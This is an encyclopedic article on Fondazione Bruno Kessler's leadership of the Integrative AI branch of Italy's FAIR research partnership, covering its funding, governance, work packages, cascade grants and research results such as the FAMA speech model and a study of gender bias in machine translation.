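# Fondazione Bruno Kessler in FAIR, Italy's national AI research partnership

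## How FAIR was set up and why FBK led a branch of it, 2021 to March 2023

Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR) is a partnership of Italian universities, research bodies and companies that studies the foundations of artificial intelligence. Italy's Ministry of University and Research (MUR) gave it about 114.5 million euros from the National Recovery and Resilience Plan (PNRR), Italy's post-COVID-19 spending programme, which the European Union pays for through its NextGenerationEU fund. The National Research Council (CNR), a public research body, proposed and coordinated the partnership. Ten thematic branches, or spokes, did the research. Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) led the second, Integrative AI, which set out to combine different AI methods in one system.

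FBK is a private non-profit research foundation in Trento, in the Italian Alps. It has worked on AI since the 1980s and has centres for the humanities and social sciences as well as technical ones. The Autonomous Province of Trento supports it through a programme agreement. In December 2021 the province also passed a resolution, available on FBK's website, about AI@TN, the foundation's joint AI project with the University of Trento. In it, the province argued for extra investment in AI, partly to help the Trento area compete for large European and national funding programmes, and named "Integrative AI" among the approaches to pursue. The province added 1.2 million euros for 2022 and 2023 on top of the programme agreement, according to *1,2 milioni alla Fondazione Kessler per studiare l'intelligenza artificiale*, a report by the local news outlet La Busa. FBK and the university, which would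 later make up FAIR's second spoke, "Integrative AI", were therefore already working together three months before the ministry asked for proposals.

### The call of March 2022

On 15 March 2022 MUR opened a call for "extended partnerships", broad networks of universities, public research bodies and companies that would each take on one of 14 themes. The themes included green energy, quantum technology, food and ageing. AI was first on the list, under the heading "foundational aspects". ResearchItaly, the ministry's research portal, reported total funding of 1.61 billion euros, at least 40% of it for southern Italy.

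Only state universities and public research organisations supervised by the ministry (MUR) could apply. MUR classes FBK as a private body, so FBK could not lead a proposal and could only join one submitted by a public body, which for the AI theme was CNR. MUR's summary of the proposal, *Future Artificial Intelligence Research*, presents FAIR as the Italian AI community's response to the National Strategic Programme on AI, which the government released in November 2021.

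MUR awarded the grant by decree on 11 October 2022, the same day as the other 13. The ministry divided the money almost equally, so the size of FAIR's grant does not show that it favoured AI. MUR's table of awards, *Decreti di ammissione al finanziamento Avviso D.D. 341 del 15.03.2022*, lists 14 grants of between 114.49 and 115.90 million euros, totalling almost exactly 1.61 billion. FAIR's was the smallest, about 6,000 euros below the next smallest.

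### Who received the money, who managed it and who did the research

The call required a "hub and spoke" structure, in which the partners create a legal entity, the hub, at the centre of each partnership. FAIR's hub is a foundation in Pisa, on CNR's research campus. The partners had first planned a consortium company but switched to a "participatory" foundation, which members join by paying into a common fund.

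The clearest account of how the hub was meant to work is a draft of its statute from September 2022, which Sapienza (2022), the Rome university that leads Spoke 5, attached to the minutes of its governing board. Under the draft, money and paperwork travel in opposite directions:

1. The ministry pays the grant to the hub in instalments and deals with nobody else.
2. The hub's board releases money for the research as the programme reaches its milestones. It can order corrections if a spoke falls behind.
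3. Each spoke's leader coordinates the research on its theme and carries it out with its affiliates, the other institutions in that spoke.
4. Spokes and affiliates report their spending to the hub, which checks the reports and sends them on to the ministry.

A spoke could also give part of the money to outsiders through open competitions, known as cascade calls. The spoke then checked the outsiders' spending before the hub did. Under the ministry's rules, only spokes "of a public nature" could run such calls. FBK is a private foundation, but it counted as public at least for this purpose. It ran cascade calls, and its April 2024 call for companies, *Bando pubblico per la selezione di proposte progettuali*, describes Spoke 2 as the public body that pays out the funds.

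The hub does no research. Sapienza's board insisted that the statutes of all the new hubs exclude research, university teaching and any technical work that would compete with the university's own, and it pointed out that the ministry's call already barred hubs from doing research or hiring researchers. FAIR's draft statute still listed advanced university training, including doctoral courses, among the foundation's purposes. The board approved the draft and authorised the rector to have such items removed.

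CNR had the most influence over the hub. Under the draft, it chose the president, who sat on the five-member board. The public founders chose three of the other members, and the remaining founders together chose one. FBK could influence the hub more directly through the scientific committee, which included the coordinators of all ten spokes. The committee only advised, but the board had to hear its opinion before adopting any multi-year scientific plan, and every six months the committee reported on results and upcoming work.

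The ministry's summary assigns the spokes as follows:

| Spoke | Theme | Leader | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-centered AI | University of Pisa | Scuola Normale Superiore, CNR |
| **2** | **Integrative AI** | **FBK** | **University of Trento** |
| 3 | Resilient AI | Università Campus Bio-Medico di Roma | University of Naples Federico II, CNR |
| 4 | Adaptive AI | Politecnico di Milano | Bocconi University |
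| 5 | High-quality AI | Sapienza University of Rome | CNR |
| 6 | Symbiotic AI | University of Bari | National Institute for Nuclear Physics (INFN) |
| 7 | Edge and exascale AI | Politecnico di Torino | International School for Advanced Studies (SISSA) |
| 8 | Pervasive AI | University of Bologna | CNR, INFN |
| 9 | Green-aware AI | University of Calabria | CNR |
| 10 | Sustainable bio-socio-cognitive AI | Italian Institute of Technology, with the University of Catania as co-leader | CNR, INFN |

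Six of the ten spokes had just two institutions, a leader and one affiliate. CNR, which coordinated the whole partnership, was also an affiliate in six spokes.

The leadership of Spoke 3 changed once before the launch. The University of Bologna's project page *FAIR* lists Naples Federico II as the spoke's leader, and FBK's 2024 call lists Campus Bio-Medico as an affiliate. The change must have happened by March 2023, because that month's announcements already place a spoke in Naples. It raised the number of spokes led by southern institutions from two to three.

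The number of partners also changed. MUR lists 27 participants, while the launch announcements give 25, leaving out the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and CINI, an inter-university consortium for computer science. These two were the only universities or research bodies on the ministry's list without a place in any spoke, so their absence did not change the research plan the ministry had published. It is unclear why they dropped out, and Bologna's page still lists them as members.

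### The budget and FBK's share of it

MUR put the total cost of FAIR at 122,043,643.75 euros and its own grant at 114,493,643.75, or about 94%. The other 7.55 million presumably had to come from the participants. Of the grant, 45.4 million euros, or 40%, was for cascade calls, which were for institutions and companies not yet part of the project. That left about 69.1 million for the original partners and the hub.

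In its launch announcement, *For a Human-Centered AI* (2023), FBK reported a three-year budget of 10 million euros for its spoke. That is about 9% of the grant, slightly less than an equal ten-way split would give.

FBK did not specify in its announcement whether the 10 million includes cascade money. If it does, FBK's branch was slightly smaller than average, since an even split of the whole grant would give each spoke 11.4 million. If it does not, the branch was one of the larger ones, since an even split of the 69.1 million would give each spoke 6.9 million, before the hub's own costs. FBK's first cascade call, the *Bando pubblico per la selezione di proposte progettuali* of October 2023, does not resolve the question either. It offered 1.35 million euros and charged the sum to the FAIR programme in general.

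The only available comparison slightly favours the second reading. Spoke 7, which also has two institutions, had 5.43 million euros, according to Politecnico di Torino's *FAIR Foundation for Artificial Intelligence is born* (2023). If both figures included cascade money, both spokes would be below the average, Spoke 7 far below it, and the other eight would have to make up the difference. That is possible, and two spokes out of ten are weak evidence. On either reading, FBK had nearly twice as much as Turin, provided the two institutions counted the money in the same way.

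### What FAIR was for

According to the 2022 proposal to the ministry, AI had made great progress, but organisations used it mostly where little was at stake. The main reason it gave for hospitals, public offices and safety-critical industries holding back was that people did not know what assumptions the systems relied on or where they failed, and so did not trust them. The proposal was written before ChatGPT was released, and its account of slow adoption is now more dated than its point about trust.

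A second complaint concerned Italian research itself. Many groups worked alone or in small clusters, too small to reach what the proposal called critical mass. FAIR was to bring them together through the spokes and through seven "transversal projects", research lines that several spokes would share. The proposal set six aims in all:

- to advance frontier research in AI;
- to reduce the fragmentation of Italian AI research;
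- to create human-centred, robust and trustworthy AI;
- to foster innovation in companies;
- to create, retain and attract talent in Italy;
- to keep the hub alive after the project.

The partners already had 350 researchers on the project and meant to recruit 150 more on fixed-term contracts, along with 100 doctoral students, some through the national PhD programme in AI. They reserved funds for southern Italy and for research by women, and wanted women to make up 33% of the people involved by the end of the project, against about 20% in Italian AI research overall. In ResearchItaly's *The future of Artificial Intelligence passes through the FAIR partnership*, Marco Conti, who chaired FAIR's scientific committee, spoke of training new talent and keeping it in Italy.

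The forecasts for industry were looser. Seven companies belonged to the partnership from the start, and more than 100 others had expressed interest. The organisers expected about 300 companies to be involved after 18 months and over 600 after three years. A letter of support takes a company very little effort, so these expressions of interest were weak grounds for expecting six times as many companies to take part.

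All of this depended on temporary funding. *Future Artificial Intelligence Research*, a project page from the Pisa research group KDD Lab, gives the original schedule as 2 January 2023 to 31 December 2025. The funding could pay to hire 150 researchers but not to keep them after it ended, which was hard to reconcile with the aim of retaining talent. Under the proposal's sixth aim, which addressed this problem, the hub would appoint an innovation manager, draw up a business plan, sell services and compete for new grants. The draft statute also set no end date for the foundation and allowed it to accept later funding.

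Membership fees could not have replaced the ministry's grant. The draft statute asked each founder for 10,000 euros at the start and capped later contributions at 20,000 a year. The hub soon asked each founder for the full 20,000 euros, to cover running costs and project expenses that the grant could not pay for (CNR, 2024). Even if all 25 partners had paid, the total would have been half a million euros, less than half a percent of the grant. A similar partnership after the PNRR would need another large public funder, or customers.

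### The launch, and FBK's reason for leading Spoke 2

The partners launched FAIR at CNR's research campus in Pisa on 10 March 2023. In FBK's announcement that day, Paolo Traverso, the spoke's scientific coordinator and FBK's director of marketing strategy and business development, described integrative intelligence as a new theory that would span many disciplines. He said FBK led the spoke because "it can count on very diverse skills among its staff". He named learning from data, reasoning with explicit models, and the humanities and social sciences, and said staff in these areas already worked closely together.

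This is a plausible account of FBK's strengths. The first two skills on his list are the two traditions of AI that an integrative programme would most obviously combine, and many AI groups are strong in only one of them. It is less convincing as a reason for FBK in particular to lead, because breadth was common in FAIR. Bologna's team for Spoke 8 drew on departments of law, philosophy, physics, economics and education, among others.

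The AI@TN resolution probably explains more. By the time the ministry opened its call, FBK and the University of Trento had a joint project, provincial money on the way and a stated wish to compete for national programmes under the same label. Probably few other partners joined with so much of a branch already in place, and FBK could start on the research programme with the institution it knew best. None of this proves that FBK chose the theme or wrote it into FAIR's plan.

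## The Integrative AI research programme and its partners, 2023 to January 2025

FBK and the University of Trento based their programme on the claim that a field split into separate specialities would not solve some complex problems. On the spoke's website, FBK argued that AI did well at tasks within a narrow domain and at complex problems that researchers could break into simpler, independent parts, but that other problems lay behind a "complexity barrier". FBK called its alternative Integrative AI, meaning theories and techniques that combine different scientific methods, technologies, disciplines and skills.

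That definition could cover almost any collaboration, but its technical core is narrower and concerns two kinds of method. Symbolic methods work on explicit statements, such as "no two trains may occupy the same section of track", and use logic to draw conclusions from them. Sub-symbolic methods, mainly neural networks, learn from examples and store what they learn as large sets of numbers that people cannot read as statements. In *Neuro-Symbolic architecture for complex task resolution*, an advertisement for a doctoral post, FBK described the two as complementary: neural networks are good at finding patterns in large datasets, and symbolic systems offer logical reasoning and representations that people can interpret.

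Paolo Traverso, the spoke's coordinator, gave a more everyday example in FBK Magazine's *AI for the future of Italy* (2025). Machine learning predicts how many tourists will visit an area, and a "what-if" tool then works out how to respond, for example by adding parking.

According to FBK, the spoke set out to provide "theoretical and experimental evidence of the advantages of Integrative AI". This wording assumes that the advantages exist, and none of the research plans describes a result that would count against the idea.

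### The nine work packages

The spoke divided its research into nine work packages, each with two leaders. FBK was in charge of five (2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.9) and the university of the other four. The last column of the table lists the transversal projects (TPs) that FBK linked to each package.

| Work package | Leaders | Aim | TP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Verification, synthesis and autonomy | Alessandro Cimatti, Roberto Sebastiani | Prove that systems behave as required; generate plans and designs automatically | TP4 |
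| 2.2 Models for integrative AI | Luciano Serafini, Marco Pistore | Combine neural, logical and probabilistic models in one agent | – |
| 2.3 Multi-perspective knowledge representation | Chiara Ghidini, Marco Roveri | Build formal models of real processes and compare them with data | – |
| 2.4 Multi-modal perception | Nicu Sebe, Elisa Ricci | Search, understand and generate text, sound, images and video | TP2 |
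| 2.5 Natural language understanding | Bernardo Magnini, Luisa Bentivogli | Make language models better informed, fairer and cheaper to run | TP2 |
| 2.6 Human-computer interaction | Giuseppe Riccardi, Massimo Zancanaro | Study how people understand, accept and judge AI systems | – |
| 2.7 Embodied systems | Luigi Palopoli, Fabio Remondino | Build robots for crowded places and for outdoor sites such as forests | TP4 |
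| 2.8 Cooperative and hybrid human-machine intelligence | Andrea Passerini, Bruno Lepri | Improve decisions that people and machines take together | TP1, TP3 |
| 2.9 Horizontal level of Integrative AI | Paolo Traverso, Paolo Giorgini | Coordinate the other eight, run pilots and award cascade grants | – |

The planned effort totals 279 person-months, or fewer than eight people working full-time for three years. The spoke's 10 million euros would pay for many more, so the figure presumably excludes the researchers hired with the grant.

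In package 2.3, FBK planned to compare a formal model of a process with records of what people had done, and to explain each mismatch as a breach, a legitimate exception or bad data. For package 2.9, FBK chose manufacturing, health, smart cities and farming as the areas for testing the combined methods.

### Proving that a neural network stays within limits

Cimatti and Sebastiani's package is the clearest example of combining logic with numerical methods. Its basic technique is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver takes a formula that mixes logical connectives (and, or, not) with statements about numbers, and searches for values that make the whole formula true. To prove that a system is safe, engineers describe the system, add the statement that something has gone wrong, and run the solver. If the solver establishes that no values fit, the failure is impossible.

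A neural network with a single unit is enough to show how this works. Let its output be y = max(0, 2x − 1), where x lies between 0 and 1. Engineers call the function max(0, z) a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it is a standard component of neural networks. Suppose that safety requires y ≤ 1. The solver receives the opposite claim, y > 1, and splits the unit into its two cases:

1. If 2x − 1 ≤ 0, then y = 0, which contradicts y > 1.
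2. If 2x − 1 > 0, then y = 2x − 1. For y to exceed 1, x would have to exceed 1, which contradicts x ≤ 1.

Both cases fail, so y never exceeds 1. A million test runs could not prove this, because they would leave infinitely many values of x untested. Each further unit can double the number of cases, which is why much of the package concerned faster solvers and ways of simplifying the system before checking it.

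Engineers sometimes need to know how likely a possible failure is. Weighted model integration (WMI) calculates this probability. An SMT solver lists every case in which the event can happen, and numerical integration then measures the probability of each. For example, suppose x in the same unit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and we want the probability that y exceeds 0.5. The first case contributes nothing because y = 0. The second requires 2x − 1 > 0.5, so x must lie between 0.75 and 1. This is a quarter of the range, so the probability is 0.25.

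For a hospital or a railway, a proof that covers every permitted input is much more useful than a good average score, but it depends on its assumptions. If a faulty sensor sends x = 1.2, the unit's output is 1.4 and the proof no longer applies. If x is usually close to 1, the figure of 0.25 is much too low.

FBK already had the SMT solver MathSAT and the model checker nuXmv for this kind of work. nuXmv takes a description of the states a system can be in and the moves between them, and looks for any sequence of moves that breaks a requirement. FBK planned to extend both tools and to try its methods on railway interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements), fault diagnosis in aerospace systems and factory planning. It also wanted its algorithms to produce proofs that others could check independently, so that users would not have to trust the verification software.

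### Logical rules inside training, and social rules among agents

SMT can check a trained network. Logic tensor networks (LTNs), which Serafini and the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, bring logic into the training. FBK listed LTNs among the existing designs that the second work package would build on.

Suppose a network gives each picture two scores between 0 and 1, one for "cat" and one for "animal", and its designers want it to respect the rule that every cat is an animal. An LTN gives this rule a degree of truth for each picture, whereas ordinary logic would count it as either true or false. One common formula for "if A, then B" is 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the scores for A and B. If a picture scores 0.9 for cat and 0.3 for animal, the rule is true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37.

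Training treats the missing 0.63 as an error and adjusts the network to reduce it. If the animal score rises to 0.8, the rule's degree of truth rises to 0.82, without anyone labelling the picture "animal". Some labelled cats are still necessary, because a network that never recognised a cat would satisfy the rule perfectly. The rule is also soft, so the trained network may still break it on a new picture, which an SMT proof would exclude.

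The same package covered agents that gather their own training data. An agent that knows the effect of an action can use that knowledge to label what it perceives. For instance, a robot that has just opened a box can photograph it and store the picture as an example of "open". The robot can also ask another agent for the label.

Pistore's part of the package dealt with societies of artificial agents, with or without people. FBK had no ready theory of how such societies adopt social rules, and it posed four questions. How does an agent that joins a society become aware of a rule and decide to adopt it? How do rules emerge from the behaviour of individual agents? How can someone change the behaviour of the whole society by proposing or imposing a rule? How should a model represent a rule so that agents can learn it and reason with it?

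In every scenario the agents could choose to break the rules. A designer who wants delivery robots to keep to the right therefore has to find conditions that make this each robot's better choice, for example because most of the others already do it, and cannot just program them never to go left.

### Language models with outside knowledge

In Magnini and Bentivogli's package, integration mostly meant joining neural models to each other and to outside sources of information. FBK thought large pre-trained language models had enough common sense but made poor use of available specialised knowledge and could not reliably keep to constraints. For example, a translator of technical manuals may have to use the client's approved term every time. The researchers therefore planned to connect models to databases, glossaries and knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things.

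They also wanted to find and reduce bias, including bias against women and minority groups. In translation, for example, the English word "doctor" has no gender, but Italian usually requires either *dottore* or *dottoressa*, and a model trained on older texts may default to the masculine. To cut energy use, the plan included compact models that are easy to train. For the same reason, FBK proposed to shrink the networks in Sebe and Ricci's package on images, sound and video by removing unneeded connections, storing numbers less precisely and training small networks to imitate large ones.

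A further task was to replace separate systems for separate language jobs with one model that could do several of them, in several languages.

### Links to the transversal projects

FBK's website lists the first four of FAIR's seven transversal projects. TP2, on vision and language, connected the packages on perception and language with similar work in other spokes. TP3 covered learning and reasoning at every scale from the individual to society. Only Passerini and Lepri's package was formally linked to TP3, though Pistore's work on social rules would also have fitted there.

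TP1 dealt with the legal and ethical design of trustworthy AI. Scholars of law, ethics and philosophy led it, and MUR expected six spokes to contribute. Some would supply formal methods for safety guarantees, and others would find ways to build legal requirements into a system or to measure compliance with the coming AI regulation. TP1 was the only transversal project with its own slot in the programme for FBK's *Spoke 2 Integrative Kick off meeting* on 23 February 2023, where the Trento legal scholar Carlo Casonato presented it.

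Passerini and Lepri were Spoke 2's formal link to TP1. Their plan, FBK's *WP8*, concerns when a person should rely on a machine's output. One condition is calibration, which means, for example, that events the system gives an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. FBK linked Cimatti and Sebastiani's verification work only to TP4, though it seems an obvious contribution to TP1 as well.

TP4 was about adjustable autonomy, meaning systems that detect when they reach the limits of what they should do alone and then request human supervision. Verification can establish those limits in advance. The robotics package covered situations in which the person may need help instead. FBK described a robotic walker or wheelchair that helps an older or impaired person through a shopping mall. The person steers while their commands are safe, and the robot takes over at least partly when the commands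 become erratic or dangerous.

A walker that overrides its user raises an ethical problem as well as a technical one, because somebody must decide what counts as erratic. That question belongs to TP1, to which the robotics package had no formal link. Riccardi and Zancanaro came closer to addressing it in FBK's *WP6*, which makes the balance between a system's autonomy and its user's control a central part of evaluating AI.

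### The cascade grants and who won them

FBK ran two cascade calls. The first opened on 27 October 2023 to universities and research bodies outside FAIR. FBK offered a total of 1.35 million euros, enough for six research objectives at 225,000 euros each, and gave projects up to 18 months.

According to FBK's programme, six university projects presented preliminary results at the spoke's workshop in Trento on 30 and 31 January 2025: MaPSART (Udine), SymboliG (Padua), MAIPM (Bolzano), AIPRAH and TALIM (both Verona) and HARMONIA (Turin). Judging by the numbers, each project probably won one objective, in which case it could receive up to 225,000 euros. All five universities are in northern Italy, so this call did not advance FAIR's aim of strengthening research in the south.

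SymboliG fitted the spoke's theme closely. It studied neural networks that generate graphs, which are structures of points and links that can represent things such as molecules. According to the University of Padua's *Symbolic conditioning of Graph Generative Models (SymboliG)*, the researchers wanted to add logical rules to these networks, partly to make them usable where training data is scarce. The project hired four postdoctoral researchers on one-year contracts.

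The second competition, in spring 2024, was for companies and had a budget of 903,351 euros. Each company had to apply alone with a project that cost at least 80,000 euros and lasted no more than a year. To meet the PNRR's climate target, FBK also required every proposal, including any on storytelling, to count as research on the low-carbon or circular economy.

The evaluation committees ranked 24 proposals, and only two fell below the pass mark of 60 out of 100. The table combines the scores in FBK's *Determinazione n. 9 di data 31 luglio 2024* (2024) with the nine winners named in the workshop programme.

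| Objective | Company | Project | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop data and environmental impact | Melixa | AGRIBEEAI | 89 |
| Analysis of data over time | Ontopic | PREDATOR | 82 |
| Analysis of data over time | Deix | INTEGRA | 79 |
| Medicine | Adler Ortho | TAIMA | 85 |
| Document analysis | Santer Reply | SYNAPTIC | 73 |
| Query answering | MyMeta | RAGWEB | 82 |
| Multilingual communication | Pi School | VIDEOLOC | 85 |
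| Geo-intelligence | Genius Loci | IGeSPi | 81 |
| Storytelling | PlayNook | QSTAI | 89 |

Eight of the nine came first on their objective. Deix came second on its own, and probably got its grant because the ranking has no entry for the ninth objective, on saving energy in distributed computing, and the call let FBK move unused money to another theme. FBK did not choose Deix on score alone, since two runners-up on storytelling had scored higher, with 86 and 80.

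The ranking does not give the size of the individual grants, but an even split would have given each company about 100,000 euros. FBK admitted the winners to funding in a separate decision on 20 September 2024, which appears on its web page for the call, *Progetto “Future Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Together the two competitions offered about 2.25 million euros, or 5% of FAIR's 45.4 million for cascade calls. That is half of what FBK would have received if the ten spokes had split the money equally.

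### The premise against AI in 2026

In December 2025 FBK Magazine restated the spoke's premise almost word for word, though progress in AI had weakened it by then. In 2026 a single general-purpose model can translate, interpret images, prove new theorems and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. When FBK wrote its plan, these jobs belonged to different specialities. Developers achieved this mainly by training large neural networks on more data and rewarding them for correct answers, without needing a new theory of integration. They produced the kind of multi-purpose model that the language package's researchers had hoped for in much the same way.

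A more favourable reading is that FBK's proposed pairing of learned and symbolic methods is now in use. Researchers check many AI-generated proofs in Lean, a symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules. A learned model finds the argument and Lean verifies it. Some developers then use Lean's results to train the model, much as an LTN uses a rule. General models also run code and consult databases as they work, so the most capable systems already combine the two methods in a sense.

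This supports a weaker claim than FBK's. A language model and a proof checker work well together without the new theory that FBK Magazine called for at FAIR's launch. The ability to find the proof also comes mostly from the model, while the checker mostly adds a reason to trust the result. The argument for combining methods is therefore strongest where somebody needs a guarantee, which favours Cimatti and Sebastiani's part of the programme. Guarantees are much harder to get outside mathematics, because a program needs an exact statement to check, as a theorem provides, and nobody has yet written one for helping an older person safely through a shopping mall.

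## What the work produced and how the project ended, 2023 to 2026

FBK gathered Spoke 2 in Trento on 30 and 31 January 2025 to report on progress. The programme included research on the cost of gender bias in machine translation, an open speech model, agents that plan how to learn, and advice for people an algorithm has rejected. The researchers credit FAIR in their funding notes for three of these four lines of work. The planning research began with other funding.

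### The cost of gender bias in translation

Researchers had mostly used automatic scores to measure translation systems' bias towards masculine forms. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 105 earlier papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 had used people to measure bias, mostly as judges of the output. The team wanted to know how much extra work the bias makes for someone who needs a correct text.

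They recruited 88 people, 74 of them professional translators and 14 high-school students. Each corrected about 30 sentences from Google Translate, half into the feminine and half into the masculine. Different people made the feminine and masculine corrections of each sentence, so differences in effort came from gender, not from harder sentences or practice. The table gives the total time for 250 sentences, in hours and minutes, and how many needed any change.

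| Sample | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear from the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, gender unclear, TED talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, gender unclear, Wikipedia | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, same Wikipedia sample | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, same Wikipedia sample | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
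| Italian, same Wikipedia sample, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long and needed about three times as many edits (the researchers' summary gives four, but their averages give 3.2). The gap was smallest where the English contained a cue such as "she". Even there, the feminine versions took 36% longer, so Google Translate sometimes got the gender wrong even when the English indicated it. The students' gap is perhaps the cleanest measure of the bias, because they fixed the gendered words and changed almost nothing else.

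The finding about money is weaker. Some translators charge by the amount of correction, and on that basis Savoldi and colleagues priced an average Italian sample at €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine. The whole difference arises because the rate goes up once edits pass 10 per 100 words, and the feminine versions averaged 10.9. With one fewer edit per 100 words, the two prices would have been the same. Translators who charge by the length of the original get the same fee either way, so they aren't paid for the extra work.

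The researchers also found that BLEU, a standard automatic score that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version, barely reflects the extra editing work. The correlation between the gender gap in BLEU and the gap in edits was −0.19, where −1 would be a perfect match. Developers therefore cannot assume that a better BLEU score means users have less to correct.

Every test sentence mentioned somebody's gender, as a CV or biography often does, so the gap would be smaller in most other texts. The study also covered only one translation system. The researchers left out ChatGPT because most people still used standard translation tools, but that choice soon became outdated. A chatbot user can state her gender in the request, but the researchers pointed out that she first has to know she needs to.

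### An open speech model for English and Italian

At the workshop, Marco Gaido spoke about steps towards an open-source speech model. Four months later, *FAMA* (Papi, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) released one that transcribes English and Italian and translates speech between them.

Developers mean different things by "open". OpenAI lets anyone download its Whisper models but has not released the training data or code. Meta's SeamlessM4T has a non-commercial licence. The OWSM team, which reproduced Whisper's style of training, released its models and code. Its training recordings were publicly available, but some did not have open licences. FBK released FAMA's models, code and data, and trained the models only on openly licensed speech.

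Open training data lets outsiders check whether a model was trained on its test material. FAMA's training data included speech from the same three collections used for its transcription tests, which probably improved its scores. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Whisper was also trained on speech from those collections.

The training set contained 152,363 hours of audio, 84% of it in English. About a third had reliable transcripts, and software transcribed the rest. Whisper transcribed 16,000 hours of YouTube videos, so FAMA was trained partly on the output of a model whose own training outsiders cannot inspect. Only 464 hours had human translations, and the researchers used another translation model to produce the rest.

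The researchers trained FAMA on transcription first and then on both tasks. Neural networks can lose an old skill while learning a new one, and in a trial run the transcription error rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. The researchers avoided most of this loss by adjusting the network in smaller steps and giving the two tasks equal time.

In the table, errors are the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100. Higher translation quality scores are better, and speed is the number of seconds of audio processed per second of computing.

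| Model | Parameters (millions) | Errors, English | Errors, Italian | Italian to English | English to Italian | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMA small | 475 | 8.9 | 12.3 | 0.774 | 0.807 | 57 |
| FAMA medium | 878 | 8.0 | 12.3 | 0.787 | 0.821 | 40 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 12.3 | 17.7 | 0.801 | – | 12 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1,550 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 0.825 | – | 7 |
| OWSM v3.1 medium | 1,020 | 9.0 | 18.6 | 0.636 | 0.337 | – |
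| SeamlessM4T medium | 1,200 | 9.9 | 12.4 | 0.831 | 0.820 | 27 |
| SeamlessM4T v2-large | 2,300 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 0.852 | 0.855 | 14 |

FAMA medium was clearly more accurate than the Whisper model of similar size and nearly as accurate as Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI had trained on more than 4 million hours of audio. Meta's larger model was the most accurate. FAMA's translation into English was worse than every rival's except OWSM's, though its translation into Italian matched SeamlessM4T medium's. The researchers' headline claim of "up to 8 times faster" compares the small FAMA with the largest Whisper. FAMA medium, which is closer to that Whisper model in accuracy, is between five and six times faster than it.

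This is a good result for a small team, and useful to anyone who wants to build on an Italian speech model without legal doubts. It has little to do with combining learning and logic, because FAMA is entirely a neural network. It is integrated only in the looser sense that one model does two language tasks.

### Robots that plan what to learn

The planning work fits the spoke's theme much better. A robot in an unfamiliar building may need to recognise whether a television is on or a box is open, and nobody can train it in advance for every object. In *Planning for Learning Object Properties* (2023), Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues used a symbolic planner to collect the training pictures for a neural network. They published the paper in the month FAIR began and credited other European, Italian and Swedish grants, so the method is FAIR's starting point in this area rather than one of its results.

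To learn what "turned on" looks like, the robot follows a plan such as this:

1. Go to a television.
2. Turn it on.
3. Photograph it from several angles and label the pictures "on".
4. Turn it off.
5. Photograph it again and label the pictures "off".
6. Train the network on both sets.

The labels require no extra work because the planner already has a rule that "turn on" leaves a television on. Before training, the robot must also have enough pictures of both kinds. If it does not, the planner makes a new plan that sends the robot to another television, or to explore for more if it has already photographed every known television.

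The researchers tested the method in 20 simulated rooms on 38 combinations of object and property, such as dirty mugs and open drawers. When the network classified an object as having the property, it was right 81% of the time, the same as a comparison network trained on separately gathered pictures. It found 71% of the objects that had the property, while the comparison network found 84%. The robot had learned in these same rooms, so the tests do not measure how well the skill would work in a new building.

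A trial with a real robot, SoftBank's Pepper, did use new objects for testing, and the equivalent figures were 88% and 95%. But it covered only four kinds of object, and Pepper handles things so poorly that it had to ask a person to open the book or fold the laptop. It also asked the person for the object's initial state, so those labels required human input.

Some failures in the simulator depended on where the robot stood. The robot was bad at telling whether a kettle was full, for example, because the water can't be seen from outside. Lamanna, Faridghasemnia and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Act for Perceiving in Partially Unknown Environments*, addressed properties that a robot can perceive only from certain viewpoints. Lamanna (2024), in *Planning and learning to perceive in partially unknown environments*, combined the pieces of this work into one design and tried it on a real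 robot with unreliable sensors and movements. In this design, the agent learns where a property is easiest to see and plans how to get there.

### Advice for people whom an algorithm refuses

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision from an automated system, for example one that has refused them a loan or a job. Most methods look for the easiest change and assume this change is equally easy for everyone. But advice to cut monthly spending is useless to a loan applicant who spends the money on treating a serious illness, and the bank's data may not show why she spends it.

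De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, designed a method called PEAR that learns such preferences by asking. They posted a first version before FAIR existed and credited FAIR in the 2024 version. In each round PEAR offers a few plans, typically two to four, that would all reverse the decision, and the applicant picks one. The method assumes that people usually pick the plan that costs them the least effort, but sometimes do not. If plans A and B cost a person C(A) and C(B), the probability that she picks A is

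e^(−λC(A)) / (e^(−λC(A)) + e^(−λC(B)))

where a higher λ means more consistent choices. Take λ = 1 and two equally common kinds of applicant. For the first kind A costs 1 and B costs 2, and for the second kind the costs are the other way round. The first kind picks A 73% of the time and the second kind 27%. So when an applicant picks A, the probability that she is of the first kind rises from 50% to 73%, and a second choice of the same sort raises it to 88%. PEAR applies this reasoning to a continuous range of preferences and selects the plans it offers so that the answers are as informative as possible. It also allows one step to change the cost of the next, since a degree may make a better-paid job easier to get.

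The researchers tested PEAR on two public datasets, one on income and one on credit. After ten questions, it found a working plan for nearly everyone in the income data, with an average effort of 147 on the researchers' scale. FARE, an earlier method from the same group that doesn't account for personal preferences, found plans for 90%, with an average effort of 286. In the credit data, PEAR found plans for 89% of applicants with an effort of 100, compared with 86% and 162 for FARE. Applicants with very low scores were harder to help, and PEAR found a plan for only 58% of them in the credit data.

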